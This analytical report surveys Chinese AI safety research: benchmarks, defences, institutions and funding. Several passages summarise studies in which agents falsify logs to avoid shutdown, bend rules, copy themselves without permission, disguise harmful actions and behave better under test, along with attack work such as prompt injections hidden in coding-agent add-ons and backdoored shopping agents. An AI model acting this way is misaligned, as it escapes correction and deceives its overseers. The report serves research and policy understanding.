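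No model was safest in every part of the benchmark, so a buyer who looked only at the overall ranking could easily pick the wrong one for a particular job. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted jailbreaks best, but it had the worst record as a planner for robots, carrying out 69% of unsafe instructions across 3,403 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 carried out only 9%. But GPT-5.2 failed every test of whether an agent stops when a person interrupts it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2%.

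Some of the benchmark's other figures look unreliable. One measure of whether models mislead a weak supervisor uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Two-thirds of the models had violation rates between 74% and 79%. If a violation means a wrong answer, that is close to the 75% expected from random guessing, although leading models of this period scored far higher on GPQA in other tests. A scoring fault seems more likely than deception at that rate. The benchmark also tests bluffing, manipulation and similar behaviours, most of them with only 20 purpose-written cases each. Some scenarios deliberately invite the behaviour, so rates near 100% don't show how often models bluff in normal use.

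### Defences

Several Chinese papers propose ways to protect open models from attackers who retrain them. *SDD*, from South China University of Technology, trains a model to give harmless, irrelevant answers to dangerous questions. Asked how to build a bomb, the model might explain how to make coffee. If an attacker then retrains it to comply with dangerous requests, its general ability to follow instructions breaks down. AI Safety in China reports that the method outperformed others on several benchmarks. Attackers can still choose a different open model, so the method protects the public only if developers adopt it widely.

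Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A model adapted to answer tax questions, for example, may also become more willing to explain how to commit burglary. Four of the 26 papers deal with this problem, two of them from Zhejiang University. One of the Zhejiang papers, *Safety at One Shot*, proposes restoring an adapted model's safety with a single training example. A Peking University team looks for safety mechanisms that remain in the model after fine-tuning and can be switched on again. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *SafeWork-R1* starts earlier and tries to develop a model's safety and ability together.

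Common unlearning methods train a model to do badly on the unwanted material, which may only suppress the knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua University instead apply a mathematical operation called projection to the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Projecting the point (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis gives (3, 0). Projecting (3, 9) gives the same result, so the operation can't be reversed.

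The team tested the method by removing school science subjects and hazardous knowledge, and it did better than the alternatives. They argue that even retraining cannot recover the erased information, but a model might learn the same facts again from a textbook and store them elsewhere. A convincing test would give an attacker the weights, relevant documents and plenty of time.

Other work protects models that design proteins. These models learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and they could propose toxins as well as medicines. In *SafeProtein*, Peking University and partners in China and the United States tested two widely used models on 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Jailbreaks succeeded in up to 70% of attempts. The test measures whether a model can reproduce known harmful proteins, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could invent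 new ones or whether people could make either kind in a laboratory.

A Zhejiang University team built a database linking harmful proteins to safe ones with related biological properties, then used it to train three protein models to prefer the safe ones. The models became safer and kept their useful abilities. Protein models, like chatbots, can become less useful if they are too cautious. A model that avoided everything resembling a toxin would be of little use to someone designing an antidote.

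### How agents fail

Research on agents grew quickly in early 2026, when OpenClaw prompted Chinese teams to publish a security framework, an audit tool and a software patch. An agent can do harm even when no one is attacking it, so many of these studies look at what it does when its task conflicts with a rule.

Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some falsified logs when they faced shutdown, and others bent rules for the person they were serving. Models with better reasoning misbehaved no less often overall, but they deceived less and more often broke rules openly and made excuses. These rates don't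 show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the researchers designed every situation to require misbehaviour.

A Fudan University team built a system for creating realistic tests without people having to write every scene. It runs files, databases and tools as real code, which keeps the environment consistent, and uses a language model for dialogue. In the team's tests, weaker agents did harm mostly through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise harmful actions as legitimate work. If this pattern holds, monitors that look only for obvious mistakes will become less useful as models improve.

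Shanghai AI Laboratory studied self-replication in two scenarios, one with a sudden rise in workload and one with shrinking computing resources. More than half of 21 models showed a tendency to copy themselves without permission. The laboratory also worked with two partners on *PACEbench*, a test of cyberattack skills on networks of several machines with real defences. AI Safety in China reports that seven models completed some simple tasks but none got past defences such as web application firewalls. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result no longer shows what the best models can do.

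Defences for agents have to follow a whole series of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *AgentDoG* is a guardrail that flags an unsafe series and identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The team reports that it beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at this diagnosis. The team has published the guardrail in three small sizes, with a test set of 500 human-checked agent interactions. Outside researchers could use the models to test whether the advantage holds on data the team did not prepare.

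Tianjin University's *AIR* is designed on the assumption that safeguards will miss some failures. It detects an incident, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. The team reports success rates above 90% at each stage. *SkillJect*, the only pure attack paper among the 26, shows why recovery matters. Its attack hides prompt injections in add-on packages for coding agents. It succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a crude version of the same attack.

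### The balance between attack, defence and tests

Placing each of the 26 papers in a single category, according to its main contribution, gives the following estimate of the field's balance.

| Main contribution | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 12 | 46% |
| Benchmark, red-teaming or study of failures | 9 | 35% |
| Study of a model's inner workings | 4 | 15% |
| Attack | 1 | 4% |

The count leaves out JailBench, CSSBench, TeleAI-Safety and ForesightSafety Bench because they were selected for being benchmarks, so including them would inflate the benchmark share. Some papers could be classified differently. *SafeProtein* and *SafeSearch*, a Tsinghua-led paper on search agents, both combine attacks with tests, and counting them as attacks would raise the share of attack papers to 12%. *AgentDoG* is a defence that comes with a benchmark.

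The sample is also small and selective. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, had collected over 700 Chinese papers by November 2025 and chooses a few that bear on the risks it cares about. Even if the sample were random, the share of papers proposing defences could be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. Roughly an estimated half of the papers propose defences and a third test models. Attacks probably make up a larger share of the wider field than of the newsletter, because a new jailbreak for an old chatbot is unlikely to interest readers who follow frontier risk.

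Counting attack papers also understates how much attack research Chinese teams do, because some papers that count as benchmarks also contribute attack methods. Liu and colleagues developed an automated way to produce jailbreaks to build JailBench, and Chen and colleagues added a new attack to TeleAI-Safety. Recording secondary contributions in a separate column would give a better measure of offensive skill.

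### Does the field mainly study content control?

Some evidence supports the view that Chinese AI safety research is mostly about controlling what models say. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT has concluded that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, several influential Chinese industry associations were also working mainly on content and data security in 2024. JailBench took its risks from a regulator's list, and Flames tests for Chinese values such as harmony.

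How much of this research concerns content control depends partly on how the term is defined. If it means stopping any harmful reply, JailBench and CSSBench are entirely about content control, as are most English-language jailbreak benchmarks. The share is much smaller if it means only enforcing political limits. The percentages in JailBench's results imply that about 105 of its 540 questions, or 19%, concern socialist core values. Public and political safety accounts for about 16% of the harmful questions in CSSBench. ForesightSafety Bench has no separate category for political content, but it includes political and historical distortion under misinformation.

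None of the 26 newsletter papers is mainly about political content. This is weak evidence that such work is rare, because Concordia AI looks for work on frontier risk and would have little reason to feature a better filter for political speech. If the papers were a random sample, finding none would suggest a true share below about 11%. The newsletter does show that Chinese researchers regularly publish papers on agents, dangerous knowledge and loss of control, which would be hard to explain if content control were nearly all they studied.

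The claim is therefore too broad. It fits official evaluations and the risk lists that some academic teams borrow from them, but it fits defence research badly, at least in the papers available here, which deal with proteins, retraining, coding agents and hazardous science. A fairer test would draw 100 papers at random from a broad search and record the share of each paper's test questions that concern politics. If a fifth of the papers were mainly political, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

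Even that count would miss papers that contain no political questions but can still be useful to a censor. Most defences work the same way whatever content they target. A method that removes a model's knowledge of how to produce a nerve agent could also remove its knowledge of a massacre, and a guardrail will block whatever its training examples mark as forbidden. To find out whether a method is used for censorship, an analyst has to examine the question banks and filters of the companies that adopt it.

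## Which institutions lead

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, probably leads Chinese research on AI safety. It contributes to about a tenth of the papers Concordia AI counts, other teams use its tests, and its director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Tsinghua University is close behind. The order below them depends on how much weight an analyst gives to research and to official roles. Peking University publishes a lot but has a less visible official role. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has a strong official role but does more testing and policy work than academic research.

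### Papers, use and official role

Rankings of institutions by output, like rankings of countries, should divide the credit for each paper among its authors, because large laboratories often join projects in a minor role. For example, a state laboratory might supply one of the five authors on each of ten papers, while a university writes four papers on its own. The laboratory leads ten to four if each institution gets full credit for every paper it worked on, but the university leads four to two if the credit is divided by author.

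Adoption of a group's benchmark or code is better evidence that others use its work than citations, the usual measure, because it takes more effort than adding a reference. An analyst can look for the benchmark's name in results published by other institutions and check how often people download or copy the code. The JailBench paper, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, compares its benchmark with Shanghai AI Laboratory's Flames and Tsinghua's SafetyBench, which counts as one use of each. Such a comparison isn't an endorsement, though, since researchers may choose a rival that is easy to beat.

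An institution has an official role if it sits on standards committees, is listed as a drafter of a standard, or does testing for a ministry. Such a role shows that it has access to regulators, which can have little to do with the quality of its research. For example, leading institutions launched CnAISDA, the network that represents China among AI safety institutes, around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that the government probably backs the network mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, so membership may reflect an institution's value in diplomacy.

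| Institution | Papers | Use by others | Official role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Probably first: on about one paper in ten | High: widely used testing platform | High: standards, testing and foreign contacts |
| Tsinghua | High: two key groups in 2024 | High: other teams compare their tests with SafetyBench | High: policy institute active in diplomacy |
| Peking University | High: two key groups in 2024 | High: other teams train and test models on its data | Unclear |
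| Shanghai Jiao Tong | High: two key groups in 2024 | Unclear | Some: agent research with CAICT |
| Fudan | Medium: one key group in 2024 | Medium: self-replication study discussed abroad | Unclear |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing institute | Medium: several large test projects | Medium: TeleAI compared its framework with PandaGuard | Medium: city government set up the Beijing institute |
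| Zhejiang | Medium: at least three of the 26 newsletter papers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Beihang | Unclear: much of its work is on images and smaller models | Some: deception benchmark discussed abroad | Unclear |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Low: at least one of the 26 newsletter papers | Unclear: JailBench is recent | Unclear |
| CAICT | Low: mainly tests and policy reports | High: companies submit models to its tests | High: ministry think tank |

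These placings are rough, and "unclear" means there is too little evidence to judge, not "low". The lists of drafters in national standards could fill several gaps in the last column.

### From 11 key groups to 28

*The State of AI Safety in China*, a report by Concordia AI, identified 11 key research groups in 2024. A group qualified if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the research, on at least three frontier safety papers. Peking University, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong had two groups each, and Fudan had one. The list also included Shanghai AI Laboratory, ByteDance's responsible AI team and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia.

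An earlier list, from October 2023, had 13 groups. Concordia removed five that had published too little relevant work since, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four. More than a third of the 2024 list was new after seven months, partly because Concordia had made its criteria stricter. The threshold is three papers, so one extra paper can put a group on the list.

The rule also favours institutions where a few professors supervise most of the work. A university with five professors who each guided two papers would have ten papers but no key group, while a university with one professor who guided three papers would have one key group. The number of key groups is therefore only a rough guide to a university's output.

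Concordia also looked at honours and found that eight of the 11 groups had at least one senior researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a top machine learning conference, or who ranked among the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. Concordia took this as a sign that the groups' safety work was probably good, while admitting that such measures are incomplete and out of date. The honours are also weaker evidence because they cover whole careers. A professor could have earned them for work on image recognition and only recently turned to safety.

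The 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026 and identifies 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. The number of groups has grown about two and a half times since 2024, while the monthly number of papers has nearly quadrupled. If a group still needs three papers to be listed, rising output alone could explain the longer list. A group that wrote one paper a year in 2024 and grew at the same pace as the field would now qualify, so the increase is weak evidence that research has spread to new places. Universities make up 71% of the list, about the same share as before.

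Universities dominate partly because China has few of the independent charities that employ many safety researchers in the United States and Britain. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the notes to a podcast episode about a two-week visit, describes Chinese safety researchers as having ordinary academic careers. One professor who had published widely on AI safety told the host that colleagues didn't discuss over lunch how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and asked whether Americans really did. Academic careers reward publication, which probably helps explain why output has grown so fast.

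Shanghai AI Laboratory's share of one paper in ten would be five or six papers in April 2026, with full credit for every paper it joined. Concordia counts the whole laboratory together but lists the groups within a university separately, and Tsinghua's groups might together match it. Concordia's focus on frontier models also puts computer security groups at places such as Zhejiang and Beihang at a disadvantage, because their research on backdoors or altered images often uses smaller models. A count limited to attacks and defences could produce a different order.

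### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and chief scientist, is known for the "45-degree line", an idea he introduced in a 2024 speech. He argued that a model's safety should improve at the same rate as its ability, which would give a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Many Chinese researchers now use the phrase. It is a useful slogan but a poor measurement, because the slope depends on the units chosen for each axis.

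The laboratory's most influential product is probably OpenCompass, a platform that runs many benchmarks on a model and reports the scores. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says it is widely used and includes safety tests made by other groups, such as one for truthfulness and one for resistance to misleading inputs. Developers who use OpenCompass will tend to run the tests it offers, which gives the laboratory influence that its paper count doesn't measure.

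Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have also studied attacks. In one project, they rewrote requests from ordinary language into computer code to test whether safety training still worked. In another, *PsySafe*, they gave groups of AI agents "dark triad" traits (psychologists' term for narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness) and studied how dangerous the groups became.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* contrasts this with the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, none of which had fulfilled them. Concordia works with the laboratory that ranks first in its own figures, but it publishes its database of papers, so an analyst can check the count.

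### Tsinghua and Peking University

Tsinghua has several strong groups. Huang Minlie's conversational AI group built SafetyBench and was one of the first in China to test chatbots systematically. Zhu Jun's group, known as TSAIL, has a background in adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model go wrong. It has also used a "virtual team" of chatbots to attack multi-agent systems by probing the different roles within them. The university's Institute for AI International Governance does policy research, and its head, Xue Lan, is well connected to Chinese policymakers.

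In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened a safety hub. Cognitive Revolution reports that speakers at the launch cited Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two shared workplaces for safety researchers, as examples to follow. The hub plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers, and a European professor on its founding board is moving to Beijing. The hub is too new to have a research record, but it could make Tsinghua the main point of contact for foreign groups.

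Peking University's best-known safety researcher is Yang Yaodong, who works on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend. His group's BeaverTails dataset contains more than 300,000 questions and answers that people have labelled for harm, and researchers elsewhere use it to train and attack models. He and his colleagues have also studied how a weaker model can correct a stronger one. In 2025 the group won a best-paper award at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, for evidence that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pre-trained behaviour when trained further. This tendency helps explain why a little retraining can undo a model's refusals.

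Another Peking University group, the Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, studies what happens inside models. Its researchers found that they could read a model's representation of people's beliefs from its internal activity. This activity appears to reflect differences between what a person believes and what is true, such as when Anna thinks her keys are in the drawer where she left them but Ben moved them while she was out.

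### Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong

Fudan's language-processing group appeared on Concordia's 2024 list. It has worked on unlearning, on hidden marks that identify AI-written text, and on *ToolSword*, a study of the risks of models using outside software. A separate computer security team, under Yang Min and Pan Xudong, produced the university's most famous result. In December 2024 it reported that an open model from Meta had made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90%.

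The researchers gave the models suitable tools and told them to replicate, so the experiment measured ability rather than inclination. The copies ran in a controlled setting, which is much easier than spreading across the internet. Some of the same researchers later wrote *Evaluation Faking*, which examines whether models behave better when they recognise a test. Both papers have readers abroad, and Cognitive Revolution treats them as counterparts to work by the American organisations Palisade Research and Anthropic.

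Shanghai Jiao Tong's two groups are Liu Pengfei's Generative AI Research Lab and the AI Security Lab. A professor from the AI Security Lab joined an international team that studied the risks of letting AI agents do scientific research. In 2026, according to AI Safety in China, researchers from the university worked with CAICT and Nanjing University on agent security. Such projects can give a university some influence on official tests even if it has no seat on a committee.

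### The computer security schools

Zhejiang University, Beihang University and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have strong traditions in computer security. Researchers there often treat a language model like a phone network or a face-recognition camera, as another system to break and repair.

Ren Kui leads a large data security programme at Zhejiang. The university's recent work on language models includes two methods for keeping safety training intact during fine-tuning, and another team there works on protein models. Zhejiang contributed to at least three of the 26 newsletter papers and Shanghai AI Laboratory to at least four, which is too small a difference to rank them.

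Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang became known for attacks on image-recognition systems, such as patterns that stop a camera from recognising a car, and has since moved on to models that handle both pictures and text. Another Beihang team, led by Wei Xingxing, worked with Tsinghua on *DeceptionBench*, which tests whether models deceive people in everyday settings such as health care and education.

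Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications is best known in this field for JailBench, from Zhang Xi's group. The university also studied misbehaving agents with China Mobile, as part of its long-standing links with the telecoms industry.

### The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing institute

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national organisation with more than a hundred institutes, so its total output is a poor guide to the work of any one group. Its most visible institute in language model safety is the Institute of Automation in Beijing, where Zeng Yi is a professor. Zeng also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. His researchers built PandaGuard and then ForesightSafety Bench.

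Beijing's city government set up the institute in September 2024, two months after Shanghai's set up a similar laboratory. Concordia AI noted at the end of that year that there had been no further news of the Shanghai laboratory's activities. The Beijing institute has been much busier, and in 2026 it was among the teams working on agent security. The city's backing gives it an official standing that most university groups lack, but its tests don't have the force of a national standard.

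Many of its researchers also work at the Institute of Automation, so counting the two institutions separately counts those researchers twice.

### Companies and spin-offs

Companies appear less often on lists of leading groups, but they have live systems, large amounts of computing power and records of real attacks. University researchers have more freedom to publish, so partnerships are attractive to both sides. For example, researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI planted backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools, and the attacks often worked.

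Ant Group, the financial technology company behind the payment app Alipay, worked with Tsinghua on agent security in 2026. It also has some influence on international standards. Its employees were the main writers of a standard for testing language model security, which the World Digital Technology Academy published in April 2024. Staff from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the experts who wrote or reviewed that standard and a companion one.

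Alibaba's contribution is harder to judge from papers. The company has published a report on its alignment work, red-teaming and content screening, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. Such reports can show what a company does in practice, but the company chooses what to include, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. Alibaba also contributes indirectly, because researchers worldwide experiment on its open Qwen models.

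China Telecom's TeleAI leads its own research, and its main contribution to this field is TeleAI-Safety. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed an early paper on unlearning by ByteDance's responsible AI team among the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. By October 2026 ByteDance had a new safety department, according to Concordia AI. The department's effect on the company's published research isn't yet clear.

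The best-known university spin-off in the field is RealAI, which Tsinghua researchers founded in 2018. It sells tools for testing AI systems against attack and for detecting deepfakes. RealAI and Zhu Jun's group altered pictures slightly to see whether chatbots would describe them wrongly. They designed the altered pictures using other models, without access to the chatbots' inner workings. The pictures fooled Google's Bard 22% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%.

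A company that sells security tests benefits when people believe that AI systems are insecure, so buyers should prefer results that outsiders can reproduce. Customers also influence what these companies study. Nick Corvino argues in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, that commercial safety providers in China depend on finding paying customers. Most buyers probably need help with the filing procedure or with fraud before they need a test for loss of control. If so, spin-offs will do more to spread established testing methods than to investigate frontier risks.

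### Joint authorship

Many of these institutions write papers together, and many work with researchers outside mainland China. Half the researchers on *CSSBench* work in Singapore. Peking University had American partners on *SafeProtein*, and Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing worked with the University of Science and Technology of China on the misuse of AI in chemistry. A ranking that credits each paper to one institution or country therefore omits some of the contributors to joint papers.

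Sorting authors by campus address is more accurate than searching for "Hong Kong", which would group the University of Hong Kong with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, which is on the mainland. Researchers at the Shenzhen university have studied whether language models can detect deepfakes. At the University of Hong Kong, Ma Yi leads work on models whose internal mathematics people can fully interpret.

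Some researchers also have more than one employer. Zhou Bowen holds a chair at Tsinghua and runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, so a paper that lists both posts can raise the totals of the top two institutions in the table. The fair solution is to divide a researcher's share of a paper equally between the employers listed. If Zhou were one of five authors and listed both posts, each institution would get a tenth of a paper for his part.

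Joint authorship shows only some of the exchange between countries. *R²AI*, a 2025 paper on making AI systems resistant and resilient, with Zhou as last author, begins by citing a research programme led by the British-based scientist David Dalrymple. At the Tsinghua launch, presenters credited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Cognitive Revolution reports that a large Chinese technology company has an agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and summarises them daily. It found little sign of similar American interest in Chinese discussions. If Western researchers read less Chinese work than they could, citation counts will understate its quality.

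An analyst can check how much an institution's rank depends on partners by counting its papers twice, once in full and once without those that have a co-author at another institution. Shanghai AI Laboratory's total would probably fall more than most, because it joins so many projects. A large drop would show that its lead in papers depends a good deal on the universities ranked below it. Its work would be no less valuable, since part of a national laboratory's job is to bring other groups together.

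## Who pays for the research

The Chinese state probably pays for most academic research on attacking and defending language models, mainly through grants for much broader subjects. China publishes no total for spending on AI safety research, so analysts have to rely on two incomplete records. Calls for proposals show what funders want, what they offer and who can apply. Acknowledgements in papers show which grants the researchers say they used. By 2024 Chinese experts were discussing a minimum level of funding for safety research, but without a total nobody could check whether the country had reached it.

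### The National Natural Science Foundation

NSFC, the main state funder of basic research, supported 58,800 projects in 2025 with 37.07 billion yuan, or about $5.4 billion (Li, 2026, *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*). The average across all the sciences was 630,000 yuan per project. For NSFC's ordinary grants, researchers propose their own topics and other scientists review them, so a professor can get funding to study jailbreaks even if no call for proposals mentions them. For its larger programmes, NSFC publishes a list of research directions, and applicants must fit one of them.

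Judging by its name, the major research programme on explainable and generalizable AI is the most relevant of these, but none of the 17 research directions in its 2025 guide concerns attacks, defences or the safety of language models. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), which CSET translated, lists poor robustness first among the basic problems of current AI. A robust model keeps working when its inputs change, including when an attacker changes them. The guide mentions robustness again only in a direction on computer-aided design, where it describes the grids that engineers use to simulate solid objects. Other directions cover virtual cells, rare diseases and structural metals.

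The next year's guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), has 11 research directions and is no more relevant to attacking or defending language models. One direction mentions safe decisions, but it concerns "world models", which predict how a physical scene will develop, and aims to help robots plan. One of its targets is for the predictions to break physical rules, such as the conservation of energy, no more than 5% of the time.

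The programme's planned grants total 48 to 60 million yuan for 2025 and 22 to 30 million for 2026. Neither year's call offered grants specifically for safety, so the drop does not show that safety funding halved. The larger sum is about 0.15% of what NSFC spent in 2025.

NSFC's special calls, which are usually one-off and cover a particular subject, have been more direct. One on generative AI closed in January 2024. Hong Kong Baptist University's notice to staff, *生成式人工智能基础研究*, lists the call's six directions, including research on "values and safety alignment" for large models. The call's guide, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, called for research to improve safety at every stage, starting with the choice of training data. The funding is hard to classify because the call groups values with safety, so some of the money could pay for political content control.

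Later that year, NSFC's *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024), a special call on data science and AI, made governance and safety one of its three themes. It listed incomplete safety rules, poor data and expensive computing among the weaknesses of Chinese AI.

Two other NSFC routes could pay for this work. One is a fund that NSFC and large companies jointly finance for basic research that industry needs. *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026) sets out its terms, and the first research direction listed there comes from the state oil company and is about plastics. The other is money for "non-consensus" projects, which are too disputed to pass ordinary review. *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026) invites proposals for such projects in the information sciences. An unusual idea about controlling advanced AI might do better there than in ordinary review.

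| NSFC call | Yuan per project | Length | Attack, defence or safety named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, closed January 2024 | 0.5 million | 1 year | Yes, in one of six directions |
| Explainable AI, 2025 | 0.4 million, 3 million or 8–12 million | 3 or 4 years | Robustness, as a general problem |
| Explainable AI, 2026 | 2 million or 3–5 million | 3 years | Robustness, and safe decisions by robots |
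| Joint fund with companies, 2026 | 2.6 million or 10 million | 4 years | Depends on the company |
| Non-consensus projects, 2026 | 1–10 million | Usually up to 5 years | Researchers choose the topic |

The sums cover direct costs, such as equipment and materials, but not the university's overheads. NSFC's major projects can be larger still. The guide from its information sciences department, 信息科学部 (2024), allowed up to 15 million yuan each, but the department planned to fund only six that year, and the first topic on its list was satellite networks.

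### The national AI programmes

The National Science and Technology Major Program on next-generation AI pays for large systems that teams build to a specification. Its June 2026 call allows up to five sub-projects and ten institutions per project, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). NYU Shanghai tells applicants to log in or write to its grants office for the full guide, but South China Agricultural University has posted it publicly on its website. When a guide is behind a login, searching for its Chinese title on other universities' research-office pages may turn up a public copy.

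The programme's office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室) issued the guide, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*. It lists six two-year tasks, with at most 43 projects in total. Nearly all the projects are about using AI in science, such as building agents that plan experiments or systems that store telescope data. Three projects, or 7%, come under a task on making scientific AI trustworthy.

That task deals mainly with hallucination, when a model states something false as if it were true. The teams must build tools that catch invented citations, contaminated data and experiments that nobody could carry out. They must also deal with attackers who poison outside tools by tampering with software an agent relies on. The targets include detecting at least 90% of false citations, and detecting and repairing at least ten new types of security risk with 90% accuracy. The guide does not list the ten types, so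 a team could presumably meet the target with fairly easy ones. The three teams will compete on the same task, an arrangement Chinese officials call a horse race.

The programme pays for some defence research, but the guide gives no sum per project, so the amount can't be worked out from it. Each project must find at least four yuan of matching money for every yuan from the central government, and the guide encourages teams to draw on local governments and the market. A paper from the project may acknowledge only the national programme, even though at least 80% of the money came from elsewhere. The rule favours universities with rich partners, and a theorist who needs only two students and some computing time would probably do better with NSFC.

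The National Key Research and Development Programme funds applied research through separate themed calls, and the size and length of grants vary by theme. Relevant calls can fall under cybersecurity as well as AI. The two national programmes share limits on applicants. According to NYU Shanghai's summary of the rules, anyone who already leads a project or sub-project in either programme can't lead one in the new call, and core team members can take part in no more than two at once. A professor who leads a medical AI project in either programme, for example, can't also lead one of the three trustworthiness projects. Some international cooperation projects with up to 4 million yuan of central government funding don't count towards a researcher's limit in the major programme.

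### Provinces, cities and state laboratories

Provincial science departments run their own funding competitions, and some name the field more openly than NSFC does. In Zhejiang the main ones are the "Pioneer" (尖兵) and "Leading Goose" (领雁) programmes for applied research, so these names are worth searching for in papers from Zhejiang University. Hunan's guide for 2026, *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南*, includes the "built-in security" of large models, meaning protection that is part of the model rather than a filter around it. But the same line of the guide also covers new model designs, reasoning and AI for science, so the province could choose every project under that line without funding any security work.

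Jiangsu province offers up to 5 million yuan for a key project in basic research, usually over three years, according to a 2026 notice from its science department (江苏省科学技术厅), *关于印发《2026年度省基础研究计划项目指南》及组织申报项目的通知*. Cities can split the cost of smaller projects equally with the province, which then pays up to 1.5 million yuan. In a third type of project, companies set the research question, help pay for the work and judge the results. A company that runs a chatbot would have good reason to ask about jailbreaks, but it might be less willing to publish the findings.

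The most explicit list of topics comes from Shanghai's commission for the economy and information technology (SHEITC). Its *2026年上海市网络安全产业创新攻关目录成果方向* covers protecting large models against poisoning, theft, tampering and adversarial inputs, controlling agents and the tools they use, and using AI to find software flaws and automate attack and defence. The list sets out what the city wants its security industry to produce, and a listed topic does not necessarily have a grant.

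State laboratories both receive and distribute money. In April 2025 Shanghai's science commission and Shanghai AI Laboratory issued a joint call for basic research on large models (上海市科学技术委员会, *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*, 2025). The call offered 500,000 yuan for one year to no more than two projects in each of its first research directions, robots that teach themselves and models that improve themselves. Helping to issue such calls gives the laboratory some say over what other institutions in the city study.

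A laboratory's core budget, which pays for permanent staff and computers, is much harder to trace than a grant because papers usually list no grant number for it. This is a serious gap, given how much Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes. An analyst can check government departments' annual budgets and procurement notices, but neither is likely to separate safety from other AI work, and a procurement notice for processors doesn't show who will use them.

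### Companies

Companies pay for research through joint funds with the state, grants to universities and the salaries of their own researchers. The grants are the easiest to see. Ant Group and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a learned society, offer 300,000 yuan per project for research on artificial general intelligence, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026). Scholars anywhere in the world can apply, but their research should fit the needs of industry.

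That is a small grant by NSFC's standards, and companies probably spend far more on in-house research. When China Telecom's TeleAI builds a testing framework, it pays for the salaries and computing itself, so the paper need not acknowledge a funder. A count of grants will therefore miss much of what companies spend.

### Independent researchers

Researchers outside universities, companies and state laboratories appear to get very little funding. Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay that independent safety researchers in China had "basically no money". This is his judgement, and there is no published figure for how much independent groups receive, but the rules on grants and donations make it easy to believe.

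The state's main grants go through host institutions. Under NSFC's 2026 application rules (*申请规定*), a researcher in China without a registered host can apply only for ordinary grants and the lowest category of youth grant, and a host must still agree and sign a contract. People abroad whom no host employs can't use this route at all. The programme on explainable AI excludes everyone without a host, as well as postdoctoral researchers and students. The Shanghai call is open to any organisation based in the city, so a small non-profit could compete for its 500,000 yuan.

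Chinese law requires a foreign non-profit to either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner on temporary projects. If it uses a partner, the money must pass through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. A foundation could still support a project at a cooperative university this way, but it would have much more trouble paying three researchers who had just left a university.

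Chinese donors have plenty of money, but little of it seems to reach this field. EconoTimes cites an estimate, from Tsinghua's philanthropy institute and a data company, that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. Companies gave 77% of this and individuals 22%. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, equal to about two-fifths of NSFC's spending in 2025. A thousandth of those research donations would pay for 29 grants of the size NSFC offered in its generative AI call. The figures don't separate AI safety from the rest of science, so they don't show how much, if any, went to it.

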